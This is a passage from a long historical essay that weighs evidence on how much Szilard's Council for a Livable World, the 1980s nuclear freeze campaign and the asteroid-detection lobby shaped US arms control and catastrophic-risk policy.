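McGovern was a former congressman who had run Food for Peace, the programme that sent surplus American crops abroad. In November 1962 he became South Dakota's first Democratic senator in 26 years. The canvass put him slightly more than 500 votes ahead, and his Republican opponent, Joe Bottum, did not concede until 5 December, according to Real Time 1960s' *Election of George McGovern to Senate is Confirmed*. The final margin was 597 votes out of about 254,000.

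McGovern would have lost if 299 of his voters had chosen Bottum instead. The Council's $20,000 comes to $67 for each of those votes. Modern experiments suggest that campaign contact in a general election wins over about one voter in 800. At that rate, McGovern's campaign would have had to reach 239,000 people, nearly as many as voted, with 8 cents to spend on each. At the most optimistic rate the experiments allow, one in 175, it would have had to reach 52,000 people with 38 cents for each. A first-class stamp cost 4 cents, so the $20,000 could have paid for reaching 52,000 people, but only barely for reaching 239,000. South Dakotans in 1962 may have been easier to persuade than today's more partisan voters, and money spent on turnout could also have helped.

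So McGovern may well have lost without the Council's money, but the same is true of anything else that was worth 300 votes to him. President Kennedy and his brother Robert had urged him to run, according to Real Time 1960s' *George McGovern to Run for U.S. Senate in South Dakota*. He was already well known, having lost a Senate race in 1960 by only 15,000 votes out of 305,000. The sitting senator, Francis Case, died that summer, which left McGovern facing a newly appointed replacement.

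The Council's evidence for its influence elsewhere is weaker. The $10,000 it sent to Clark was at most 1% of the cost of a campaign in a state as large as Pennsylvania. In 1963 Szilard named three candidates whom the Council had recommended the year before, but its 1968 brochure gave the number as eight, six of whom won. One of the six was William Fulbright of Arkansas. In June 1962 Szilard had advised against sending Fulbright money because he considered the senator's re-election a "foregone conclusion".

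According to the brochure, 22 of the 27 Senate candidates the Council backed from 1962 to 1966 won. But only six of those winners were challengers, sitting senators usually win without help, and the Council considered candidates' chances before choosing whom to back. Council for a Livable World (2022) says it has helped to elect 400 members of Congress. These are endorsed candidates who won, and nobody has shown how many would have lost without the Council's help. *It's our birthday! 30 facts you might not know about the Council* (2020) reports that the Council raised nearly $1.2 million for candidates in 2018, when a single close Senate race could cost tens of millions.

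### The Senate's votes on arms control

Szilard's purpose was to change votes in the Senate, and there the record is public.

| Year | Measure | Vote | Compared with the number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 80–19 | 14 to spare |
| 1969 | Amendment to stop deployment of Safeguard, a missile defence system | 49–51 | 2 short |
| 1988 | INF Treaty, banning intermediate-range missiles based on land | 93–5 | 27 to spare |
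| 1992 | START, cutting long-range weapons | 93–6 | 27 to spare |
| 1999 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 48–51 | 19 short |
| 2010 | New START, cutting long-range weapons further | 71–26 | 6 to spare |

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In his speech, Szilard had called bomb tests a peripheral issue, but he expected a hard fight over ratification, and the Council testified for the treaty. McGovern, Clark and Morse all voted for it, though it would still have passed with 11 votes to spare if all three had voted against it.

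A few seats mattered far more in 1969, when President Richard Nixon wanted to build Safeguard, a system of interceptor missiles to protect American missile bases. Its opponents tried to amend a military spending bill, which required only a simple majority. On 6 August one amendment tied at 50–50, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew voted against it. Another, shown in the table, lost by two votes. One more senator on the opponents' side would have carried the first amendment, at least in the Senate. By then the Council had worked on the question for years, and missile defence was one of the two main subjects of its recent seminars for senators and their staff. The Council and the many physicists who testified against Safeguard can fairly claim to have helped make the vote that close. Three years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, and Nixon's officials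 said that Safeguard had given Moscow a reason to bargain.

The Council attached no conditions to its support, and the senators it helped did not always agree with it afterwards. In the autumn of 1963 it sent $30,000 to three senators for their next campaigns, including Gale McGee of Wyoming and Quentin Burdick of North Dakota. McGee later supported the Vietnam War, and someone drafting the 1968 brochure wrote "The traitor" beside his name. Burdick backed out of giving a speech for the Council on freezing missile numbers because, according to a staff note, he was afraid of what the columnist Holmes Alexander might say. Szilard had hoped that campaign money would give senators the courage to say in public what they said in private.

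The votes of 1988 and 1992 were too lopsided for a lobby to have decided them (the 1988 count was 93 to 5), and they owed more to the presidents who asked for them. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, both Republicans, had negotiated the treaties, and most Democrats already favoured arms control. The leaders of both parties had also set up a group of 12 senators in 1985 to follow the negotiations. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group* gives the group some of the credit, but says its influence is hard to demonstrate because both parties then thought arms control vital.

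Democratic presidents had a harder time getting arms control treaties through the Senate. In 1999 more senators voted against the test ban treaty than for it, although it needed a two-thirds majority. In 2010 only 13 Republicans voted for New START, which needed at least seven of them to pass. Jon Kyl, the chief Republican negotiator, used the senators' group to attack the treaty and pressed for spending on the nuclear stockpile. Barack Obama's administration promised more than $85 billion over ten years for the weapons complex, far more than any campaign fund could offer.

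The Council for a Livable World says that it gave members of Congress information to help ratify New START and several other treaties, and that it was "key" in urging Congress to halt nuclear testing in 1992. There is little independent evidence for these claims. The best support for Szilard's idea comes from the long careers of two senators the Council backed. Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican whom it supported when he first ran for the Senate in 1966, was a sponsor of the 1992 law that halted testing, and the halt lasted for more than thirty years. The Council was also among the first groups to endorse Joe Biden, who won a Senate seat in Delaware in 1972 by 3,162 votes. Szilard had recommended this kind of early support for little-known candidates in small states. Biden led the White House's effort to win senators over to New START in 2010, and as president he extended the treaty in 2021.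 Hatfield was already a popular governor when he ran, however, and nobody can show that the Council's help decided either race.

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It could be extended only once, for up to five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The Senate had no vote on the expiry, because senators can approve or reject a treaty but cannot make a president negotiate one. Szilard saw this limit in 1962, when he wrote that no amount of political pressure could force an administration to do something nobody inside it wanted.

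### Scientists against Goldwater

In 1964, while the Council was helping individual Senate candidates, a much larger group called Scientists and Engineers for Johnson-Humphrey campaigned for President Lyndon Johnson and his running mate, Hubert Humphrey. Their Republican opponent, Senator Barry Goldwater, had voted against the test ban. The New Atlantis (2004) reports that the group signed up 50,000 members and raised half a million dollars, about 15 times what the Council had forwarded to candidates in 1962. It paid for thousands of radio advertisements and published a booklet called *The Alternative is Frightening*. Several members had helped to develop nuclear weapons, and the group's main argument was that Goldwater could not be trusted with them.

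Some of this effort went to reaching people who already agreed. The Harvard Crimson's *Leading Scientists Support Johnson Hoffmann Aims* (1964) describes a very subdued rally at which every speaker called Goldwater unfit for office and nobody in the audience needed persuading. The advertisements reached a wider audience. According to Pacific Standard, the political operative David Garth boasted afterwards that any beer drinker in Pittsburgh knew that "the smartest people in this country considered Goldwater unfit". Johnson won 61% of the vote, too large a share for the scientists to have decided the result.

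The scientists and engineers who organized for Johnson and Humphrey in 1964 denied being partisan. One wrote to Chemical and Engineering News that the Pennsylvania committee included Republicans and independents (*Committee of scientists and engineers for Johnson and Humphrey*, 1964). But the group existed to elect one party's candidates, and its members had no say over what Johnson did next. *Physicists and the elections* (Physics Today, 1966) reported that by November 1966 they had largely repudiated his administration. The science journalist Daniel Greenberg, quoted in The New Atlantis, found that even scientists who had feared Goldwater came to doubt whether science belonged in party politics.

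It is difficult to measure how much credibility they lost. Pacific Standard says the public has associated scientists with the Democratic Party ever since, and cites a 2009 survey in which 55% of scientists called themselves Democrats and 6% Republicans, compared with 35% and 23% of the public. The survey figures show scientists' party affiliation rather than how much the public trusts them, and the 1964 campaign is only one possible cause of that affiliation. Another is that Goldwater wanted a smaller federal government, which was by then the main source of money for research.

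More direct evidence comes from the March for Science, a set of demonstrations in 2017, soon after Donald Trump took office. Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* cites a study which found that liberals thought better of scientists after the march and conservatives thought worse of them. A group trying to win a presidential election might accept that trade-off, but it is a bad one for supporters of a treaty, who need two thirds of the Senate and can almost never get that from one party.

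The Council's method was safer in this respect, though it did not produce an even balance between the parties. Of the 22 winners it listed for 1962 to 1966, 18 were Democrats. Szilard told supporters in 1963 that the imbalance did not reflect bias. He had rated senators from zero to ten on their votes about the United Nations, arms control, foreign aid and trade. None of the Republicans facing re-election in 1964 scored above six, and Goldwater scored zero. Before the 1974 elections the Council sent its supporters a list of 16 senators with distinguished records, four of them Republicans. Since then Republicans have grown much more sceptical of binding international agreements, so a fund that judges candidates by their votes on treaties now has few Republicans to choose from.

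## The nuclear freeze campaign, 1980 to 1987

Szilard's Council for a Livable World tried to change arms control policy by helping a few dozen Senate candidates, while the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s sought support from ordinary voters. The campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. More than 70% of Americans supported this in polls, and the House of Representatives passed a version of the proposal in 1983. The Democrats campaigned on the freeze in 1984, but Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states.

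### Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg, who wrote the freeze proposal, began as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. According to a book published by Macmillan, she learned there that test ban talks had broken down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow only three. She wondered why they hadn't settled on five. She later studied arms control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in 1979 she founded a small research institute.

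Peace groups were then asking the United States to stop building nuclear weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, recounts that Forsberg urged them in December 1979 to ask both countries to stop, arguing that most Americans would then agree with them. Her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" came out in April 1980. The goal, she said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

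"Mutual" meant that both countries would stop, and "verifiable" meant that each could check that the other had stopped. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* lists what the proposal would have ended: nuclear tests, the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons, the assembly of additional warheads, and the testing, production and deployment of missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry nuclear weapons. Each side could repair its existing weapons or replace them with identical ones. Reductions would follow in later negotiations.

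Earlier agreements were much narrower. SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979 but the Senate never voted on, capped each side at 2,250 missile launchers and bombers, set lower limits on some types, and let both sides modernise within the caps. *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), explained that negotiators had chosen to count launchers because satellites could see them. Satellites could also detect missile flight tests and most deployments, but production was much harder to monitor.

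Forsberg's supporters replied that a total ban was in some ways easier to check than a limit, since any sign of production would be a violation. They also argued that a few more warheads from a hidden workshop would not matter when each side already had 20,000 to 30,000. This reply was strong for large missiles but weak for cruise missiles and for fighter aircraft that can carry either ordinary or nuclear bombs. Some analysts who had considered SALT II verifiable thought that checking these weapons would take inspections too intrusive for either government to accept.

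Freeze supporters and the Reagan administration also disagreed about which superpower was ahead. Supporters said the two were roughly equal, with more launchers on the Soviet side and more warheads on the American side. Reagan said the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority", which a freeze would lock in. His administration feared that accurate Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos, and a freeze would have stopped the weapons meant to counter this threat, including the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Supporters answered that American submarines and bombers would survive any such attack and could retaliate.

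Some arms control advocates were unhappy too. They expected a freeze to take years to negotiate and thought the Senate should ratify SALT II, which was already written and required cuts in Soviet launchers. Others shared these doubts but endorsed the freeze to push Reagan into talks.

### Why the idea spread

The freeze first went to a vote in November 1980, sooner than the campaign's leaders wanted. Local activists put it on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts, and it won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. It passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Reagan carried the same day, according to Henry Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a study based on White House files.

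People could support the freeze without technical knowledge of nuclear weapons. Because it asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop, it also answered the charge of one-sided disarmament, which had kept many churches and unions away from peace groups. The organisers turned down offers of space from East Coast groups and put their headquarters in St Louis, in the Midwest. The National Council of Churches, the Roman Catholic bishops, the American Nurses Association and 25 national unions eventually endorsed the freeze. The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, took longer. In California in 1982, it declined to back the freeze because it wanted the SALT II arms control treaty ratified first.

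Reagan also helped the campaign without meaning to. Members of his administration talked about fighting and surviving a nuclear war, military spending rose steeply, and the government took more than a year to propose talks on long-range weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) ironically credited Reagan with the revolt. Forsberg disagreed, saying in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987* (1987) that there would have been a freeze movement even if Jimmy Carter had been re-elected. The Massachusetts vote, held before Reagan took office, supports her view of the movement's origins. But the campaign probably would not have grown so large under a president who was already negotiating.

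### Town meetings, ballots and polls

In March 1982, 159 of the 180 Vermont town meetings that considered the freeze voted for it. On 12 June, supporters rallied in New York. Wittner puts attendance at nearly a million, while Forsberg later spoke of half a million in Central Park. Campaigners also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

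Wisconsin voters approved a freeze measure in September 1982, and nine more states voted on freeze measures in November. Eight passed them: California, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, New Jersey, North Dakota, Oregon and Rhode Island. Arizona voters rejected theirs, which would also have created an annual "Peace Sunday".

| State | Yes | What the measure asked for |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 66.0% | A mutual freeze, with the savings going to tax cuts and human services |
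| Oregon | 61.5% | A letter from the governor urging a freeze that both sides could check |
| Rhode Island | 58.7% | A presidential proposal to Moscow for a mutual, verifiable freeze |
| California | 52.3% | A letter from the governor, as in Oregon |

About a third of the American electorate could vote on these measures or the city and county ones. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) says that a third of the electorate did vote on the freeze, which is too high because most eligible Americans did not vote that year.

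None of the ballot measures bound the federal government, and voters gave up nothing by voting yes. New Jersey's question even promised a benefit. Lowenthal and Freedman found that a freeze would have affected at least $14.5 billion of the 1983 military budget request. That was a substantial sum but a small part of the federal deficit, which official estimates put between $102 billion and $182 billion.

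National pollsters asked a similar question. In April 1982 an AP/NBC poll found 74% in favour of a bilateral, verifiable freeze and 18% against. Five polls in 1983 averaged 72% to 20%. The wording matters because it specified a verifiable freeze, and experts disagreed about whether a freeze could be verified. Someone who thought the Soviet Union would cheat could consistently support a verifiable freeze and oppose any freeze on offer. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* describes a Gallup poll in which most evangelicals approved of Reagan's nuclear policy but would also accept a freeze under the right conditions. On several key questions, between a quarter and a third of evangelicals had no opinion. A Newsweek poll in March 1982 found 60% in favour of a freeze, although 43% had never heard of the campaign.

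The campaign faced its hardest test in California. The businessman Harold Willens financed much of the campaign for Proposition 12, which spent about $2 million on advertising. In one advertisement Paul Newman and Jack Lemmon threatened each other with lit matches while standing in gasoline. In an opposing advertisement, the actor Charlton Heston said that the Soviet Union would not honour a freeze and that nobody could verify one. Reagan came home in July to warn of "nuclear blackmail". Proposition 12 won 52% of the vote, about 20 points below support for a freeze in national polls, so support probably fell when voters heard the opposing case.

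White House officials took the movement seriously. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, told Wittner that he had chaired a group from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies that sent officials around the country to speak against the freeze. In November 1982 Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped instigate it. Moscow praised the campaign and offered a freeze of its own, but the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said the FBI and CIA had found no evidence of Soviet control. The FBI's report, released the following March, supported this.

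### The freeze in Congress

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982, with an identical one in the House. They softened Forsberg's demand by asking the United States and the Soviet Union to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze, instead of calling for the immediate halt that many activists expected. Reagan backed a rival resolution for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced" levels. This let him say he favoured a freeze too, but only after reductions that would take years to negotiate, and he could keep building weapons in the meantime.

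The House chose between the two approaches on 5 August. William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, moved to replace the immediate freeze with one that followed reductions, and won 204 to 202. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the amendment would have failed. The House then passed the amended resolution 273 to 125.

Freeze supporters claimed that the November elections had gained them 20 to 30 seats in the House. The Democrats gained only 26 seats in total, during a recession with unemployment above 10%, so the freeze can't account for more than a few of them. The next month Congress withheld production money for the MX. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history. The movement had helped, but many members who opposed a freeze also doubted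 the MX because the air force had not found a safe way to base it.

In 1983 the House debated a new freeze resolution for more than 40 hours over seven weeks. Opponents asked whether it would stop a particular submarine or bomber, and whether it would bind the negotiators in Geneva. Sponsors gave different answers because the campaign had never produced an authoritative detailed text. Robert Michel, the Republican leader, compared the resolution to "50 pounds of jello", according to Illinois Periodicals Online.

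The House passed the freeze resolution on 4 May by 278 votes to 149, after accepting amendments that changed its effect. One would end any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Another, summarised in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, provided that nothing in the resolution would prevent the United States from modernising or deploying its weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. Members could therefore vote for the freeze and still vote to build the weapons it was meant to stop. Many did, and within weeks Congress released money for the MX missile.

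The Republican Senate never passed a freeze resolution. On 31 October 1983 Kennedy offered the freeze as an amendment to a debt-ceiling bill, and the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set it aside. Republicans held 55 seats, so the majority included at least three Democrats. Kennedy's side had expected to lose but wanted every senator on record before an election year.

The movement's leaders then asked Congress for a binding law to cut off money for warhead tests and new missiles for as long as the Soviet Union also halted them. Members could no longer support the freeze and also vote for the MX missile, and fewer of them supported it. The freeze's earlier vagueness had enlarged the coalition, but it had also hidden how few members would give up a weapon for it.

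### Election committees and the Democratic platform

In June 1983 the campaign's supporters founded a political action committee called Freeze Voter '84. According to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Freeze Voter Records*, it raised nearly $3.5 million and had 20,000 volunteers, with 40 affiliated committees in 32 states. The money was less than a tenth of the public grant that each presidential candidate received for the autumn 1984 campaign. Much of the committee's work was finding freeze supporters and getting them to vote. Its candidates won four of its eight target Senate races and 25 of its 35 target House races, though nobody knows how many would have lost without its help.

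Representative Edward Markey, the freeze's chief sponsor in the House, had his own committee, the U.S. Committee Against Nuclear War. It raised $1.3 million in four years and spent about $40,000 of it, or 3%, on helping candidates, according to Washington Monthly. By comparison, a committee affiliated with the Council for a Livable World passed on 27% of its income to candidates in 1984, not counting the donors' cheques it forwarded. Most of the money Markey's committee raised paid for more fundraising letters. The average gift was $22, and the committee had promised donors in its letters that their money would help elect freeze supporters. Markey said that the letters also spread the movement's message to millions of people and that conservative groups raised money in the same way.

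The Democratic Party endorsed the freeze at a conference in July 1982. More than 150 Freeze Voter activists were delegates at its 1984 convention. The platform promised that on inauguration day a Democratic president would suspend nuclear tests and the testing and deployment of new long-range missiles for a fixed period, if Moscow did the same, and would then negotiate a full freeze. Walter Mondale, the nominee, had long supported the idea. Senator Alan Cranston, who had centred his bid for the nomination on the freeze, withdrew after the first primary.

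### The landslide of 1984

In 1984, Reagan won 58.8% of the vote to Mondale's 40.6%. In the polls, 72% of people favoured a freeze. If voters held the same views, at least 31% of them favoured a freeze and chose Reagan.

ABC's exit poll is the best evidence that the freeze carried little weight in people's votes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Voter mix is key to Reagan win* reports that 16% of voters had the freeze in mind and that two thirds of them backed Mondale. He therefore won about 36% of everyone else. If the freeze voters had split like the rest, his total would have been about five points lower. Five points is a fair upper limit on what the issue gained him, and the true gain was probably smaller, since many of the people who cared about a freeze were already Democrats. He lost by 18 points. For the freeze to have carried him to 50%, about 46% of voters would have needed to have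 it in mind and split the same way.

Voters also had reasons to trust Reagan. Time's *Election '84* reports that 28% of voters based their choice on leadership, and that 83% of them chose him. Military spending was the only issue that seemed to hurt him. The economy was growing, and voters who felt better off than four years earlier backed Reagan by 84% to 15%. Some people may have wanted a freeze and thought Reagan was the better candidate to negotiate one, but the exit polls did not measure this.

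Reagan had also changed how he talked. In April 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters that he was with them. White House memos show that this was partly tactical. One aide advised that the administration had to adopt "freeze language" to win over any significant part of the movement. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. Edward Teller, the physicist who had refused to endorse world control in 1945, had recommended such technology to him as a "uniquely effective" reply to the freeze. By January 1984 Reagan was talking about an imaginary Russian couple and an imaginary American couple comparing notes about their children.

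Maar thinks the missile defence plan did the most to take away the movement's momentum. Forsberg complained to WGBH that politicians had deflected the movement with "lip service". The polls only partly fit these accounts. Support for a freeze was as high in 1983 as in 1982, so Reagan did not turn people against the idea. His plan and the talks he had opened may have made the choice seem less urgent. The Soviet Union's shooting down of a Korean airliner in September 1983 also helped him. Low salience remains the better-supported explanation, because it accounts for the result even if nobody changed their mind about the freeze.

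By 1987 Freeze Voter's director admitted that the public was losing interest in the issue, and donations had fallen. The national campaign merged that year with SANE, an older peace group. But there were still more local groups than before the campaign. Forsberg told WGBH that the country had a few hundred in the late 1970s and that her 1986 directory listed 5,000.

### Who deserves credit for the INF Treaty

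In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty, which abolished both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The dispute began ten years earlier, when the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to install American Pershing II and cruise missiles in response, while offering to negotiate. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped the SS-20s and its older missiles of the same class.

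Wittner argues that protest produced the change in Reagan's policy. He quotes David Gergen, the White House communications director, who said many there saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". In the autumn of 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that if "arms control remains an issue", perhaps he should propose abolishing all nuclear weapons, so he was evidently thinking about politics. Paul Lettow and other historians reply that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for years and was acting on his own convictions. He could have had both motives, but conviction doesn't explain why he waited until 1982 to open talks on long-range weapons.

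The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf made a narrower claim in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), about how protest affected American decisions to enter arms talks. The dates fit this claim. Congress received the freeze resolution in March 1982, Reagan announced his arms control proposal for long-range weapons in May, and talks opened at the end of June. Maar lists David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) among the works that find the movement effective, but the book gives more attention to how officials and legislators absorbed the movement by offering concessions well short of a freeze.

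It is harder to credit the American campaign with the zero option itself, because Reagan announced it four months before the freeze reached Congress. European protest mattered more at that stage. Reagan recalled, in a passage quoted by the History News Network, that his secretary of state wanted early talks partly because of opinion in West Germany. At the time, most observers thought the zero option was designed for Moscow to refuse.

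Those who credit Reagan's pressure have a strong argument against the freeze. In 1982 the Soviet Union had about 600 intermediate-range missiles that could hit American allies, and the United States had no comparable missiles in Europe. A freeze would have left the Soviet missiles in place and kept the American ones out, giving Reagan much less to trade. NATO began its deployment in November 1983 despite enormous demonstrations, and four years later the Soviet Union agreed to give up more than twice as many missiles as the United States did.

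But the deployment alone did not bring agreement. The Soviet delegation walked out when the first missiles arrived, and talks resumed only in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power. Gorbachev accepted the unequal cuts, and in 1987 he stopped insisting that Reagan first accept limits on missile defence. He also agreed to let American inspectors watch the gates of a Soviet missile factory. Critics of the freeze had doubted that Moscow would ever allow this.

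Wittner also credits the movement with some of this, because Gorbachev met Western activists and said his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. But Gorbachev had good reason to flatter them in public, and the struggling Soviet economy gave him other motives for ending the arms race. The protesters' most plausible contribution to the treaty is that they made it politically risky for Western governments to abandon negotiations, so the zero option was still available when a Soviet leader was willing to accept it.

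## Asteroid detection and the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The nuclear freeze was popular but never became law, whereas Congress has passed two measures against global catastrophe that few voters had heard of. One directs NASA to find asteroids that could hit the Earth. The other, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, directs the Department of Homeland Security to assess the dangers that could set back or end civilisation, and to plan for the aftermath.

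### From the dinosaurs to a survey plan

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel reported in *Science* that a thin layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out held far more iridium than the rock around it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids. They concluded that an asteroid about 10 km across had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to stop plants growing. Many geologists doubted this until 1991, when researchers identified a buried crater of the right age and size in Mexico.

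In 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide came within 700,000 km of the Earth, less than twice the distance to the moon, and nobody noticed until it had passed. The next year the House committee that oversees NASA asked for two studies, one on finding such objects faster and one on deflecting or destroying them. NASA held a workshop on each.

The detection workshop, chaired by the astronomer David Morrison, published its plan in 1992 as NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, borrowing the name from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. At the existing pace, astronomers would have needed several centuries to find nearly all the large asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit. The workshop thought a dedicated network of six telescopes, with mirrors two to three metres wide, could do it in about 25 years. The network would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

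### The arithmetic of a rare impact

In *Nature* in 1994, Clark Chapman and Morrison made the case for spending the money. They defined a global catastrophe as one that would kill a quarter of the world's population, which was then about 5.6 billion. They estimated that an asteroid big enough to cause one, a little under 2 km across, hits Earth about every 500,000 years.

expected deaths per year = (5.6 billion × ¼) ÷ 500,000 = 2,800

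Each person's risk was therefore 1 in 2 million a year, or about 1 in 29,000 over a 70-year life. Chapman and Morrison allowed for lifetime odds between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 250,000.

The yearly average is a little misleading, because either a large asteroid is on course to hit within the next century or none is. There was about a 1 in 5,000 chance that a survey would find one. Multiplying that chance by 1.4 billion deaths gives 280,000 expected deaths over the century. Building the network and running it for 25 years would have cost $300 million, or about $1,100 per expected death prevented, if engineers could deflect whatever astronomers found. If deflection worked only one time in ten, the figure would be $11,000, still far below the roughly $10 million at which regulators value a life.

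Deflection worried people more than detection did. At the second workshop, Edward Teller and other weapons scientists discussed using nuclear explosives against asteroids. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro replied in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. They thought misuse was a greater danger over the next century than a natural impact, and wanted governments to search for asteroids first and leave deflection until the search found a threat. Supporters of deflection answered that an attacker would have to steer an asteroid precisely for years, and other countries could watch this happen. NASA's later targets covered only detection, so this dispute didn't delay them.

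### Two goals for NASA

Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, told a House subcommittee that ten years earlier the subject had very little support outside the House committee. In July 1994, more than 20 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. While fragments were still falling, the House science committee voted to have NASA plan a ten-year search for every nearby object over 1 km. The committee could act so quickly because the Spaceguard plan was already two years old.

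NASA took four more years to adopt a target. In March 1998 astronomers announced that an asteroid might pass dangerously close to Earth in 2028, and withdrew the warning a day later. In May, the month the film *Deep Impact* opened, NASA told Congress that it would find 90% of near-Earth objects over 1 km across within ten years.

NASA never built the six telescopes. The US Air Force already had telescopes in New Mexico for tracking satellites, and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology adapted them to look for asteroids. This made the search cheap, and NASA spent about $4 million a year on it. By September 2011 astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981 objects, or 93%. NASA had missed its deadline by two or three years. None of the asteroids found would hit the Earth in the next century.

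In 2003 NASA asked a team of scientists what to do about the smaller objects, which are far more numerous. The team recommended finding enough of them to remove 90% of the remaining risk, which meant looking for objects as small as about 140 metres across. Congress wrote a version of this into law in 2005 as the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, one section of a bill setting policy for all of NASA. Brown, a California Democrat who died in 1999, had chaired the House science committee when the comet hit Jupiter.

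| | NASA's 1998 goal | Brown Act's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to find | 90% of those over 1 km | 90% of those 140 m or larger |
| Estimated number | About 980 | About 25,000 |
| Damage from one impact | Global | Regional |
| Deadline | End of 2008 | End of 2020 |
| Result | 93% by September 2011 | Less than half by May 2026 |

The Brown Act set a goal but provided no money, because Congress decides spending in separate bills. In 2007 NASA told Congress that it could not afford to start a new programme.

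The case for the second search was also weaker because the first had removed most of the danger. In 2010 the National Academies estimated that impacts would kill an average of 91 people a year worldwide, or 9,100 over a century. If a $1.2 billion telescope could remove all of that risk, which no telescope could, it would cost about $130,000 per expected death prevented. That is still cheap if American taxpayers are willing to protect everyone. If only American lives are counted, about 4% of the total, the cost is about $3 million each, which is within the range regulators accept but no longer an extraordinary bargain.

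### DART and NEO Surveyor

NASA tested asteroid deflection on 26 September 2022, when its DART spacecraft crashed at about 6 km per second into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Neither asteroid posed any danger to the Earth. NASA had defined success as shortening the time Dimorphos took to complete an orbit by at least 73 seconds. The crash shortened it by about 32 minutes, from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 23 minutes, partly because debris flying off the surface added to the push. The mission cost about $325 million.

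The crash changed the asteroid's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second. An asteroid orbiting the Sun that received the same push along its path would drift from its original course by roughly three times that speed multiplied by the time elapsed. After ten years it would be about 2,600 km off, less than half the Earth's radius. It would take about 25 years to drift a full radius. A heavier spacecraft, or several, could deflect an asteroid farther, but only if astronomers found it years in advance.

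NEO Surveyor is a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat. Many asteroids are too dark for ordinary telescopes to see easily, and others approach from the direction of the Sun. The telescope's scientists had entered an earlier version in NASA's competitions for planetary missions three times since the mid-2000s, but it was not selected. Those competitions reward scientific discovery, and the telescope was mainly for public safety. NASA adopted it as a separate project in 2019.

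The price of NEO Surveyor roughly doubled, from an early estimate of $500–600 million to $1.2 billion, according to Behind the Black's *NASA approves $1.2 billion asteroid-hunting space telescope*, and budget pressure delayed the planned 2026 launch by two years. Congress added $50 million for 2023, but a NASA official quoted in *Startvorbereitung von NEO Surveyor* said this was not enough to restore the earlier date. NASA committed to launching by June 2028.

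The project has since recovered some of the lost time. JPL's *NEO Surveyor* gives a launch date of no earlier than September 2027, and NASA (2026) reported in October that the sunshade, the largest part of the spacecraft, was approaching its final form. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* describes a survey lasting at least five years. NASA expects to find about two thirds of the objects in that time and 90% in ten to twelve years, which would meet the Brown Act's goal in the late 2030s, nearly two decades late.

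### How the 2022 Act reached the Senate

NASA looks for asteroids, the health department prepares for pandemics and the State Department negotiates on nuclear weapons. Researchers who study global catastrophic risk had long argued that somebody should compare these dangers and look for ones that no agency covers. Jared Brown was one of the people who brought this argument to Congress. He had worked on emergency management and homeland security at the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for members of Congress, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research group he advised. He also worked for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other extreme risks.

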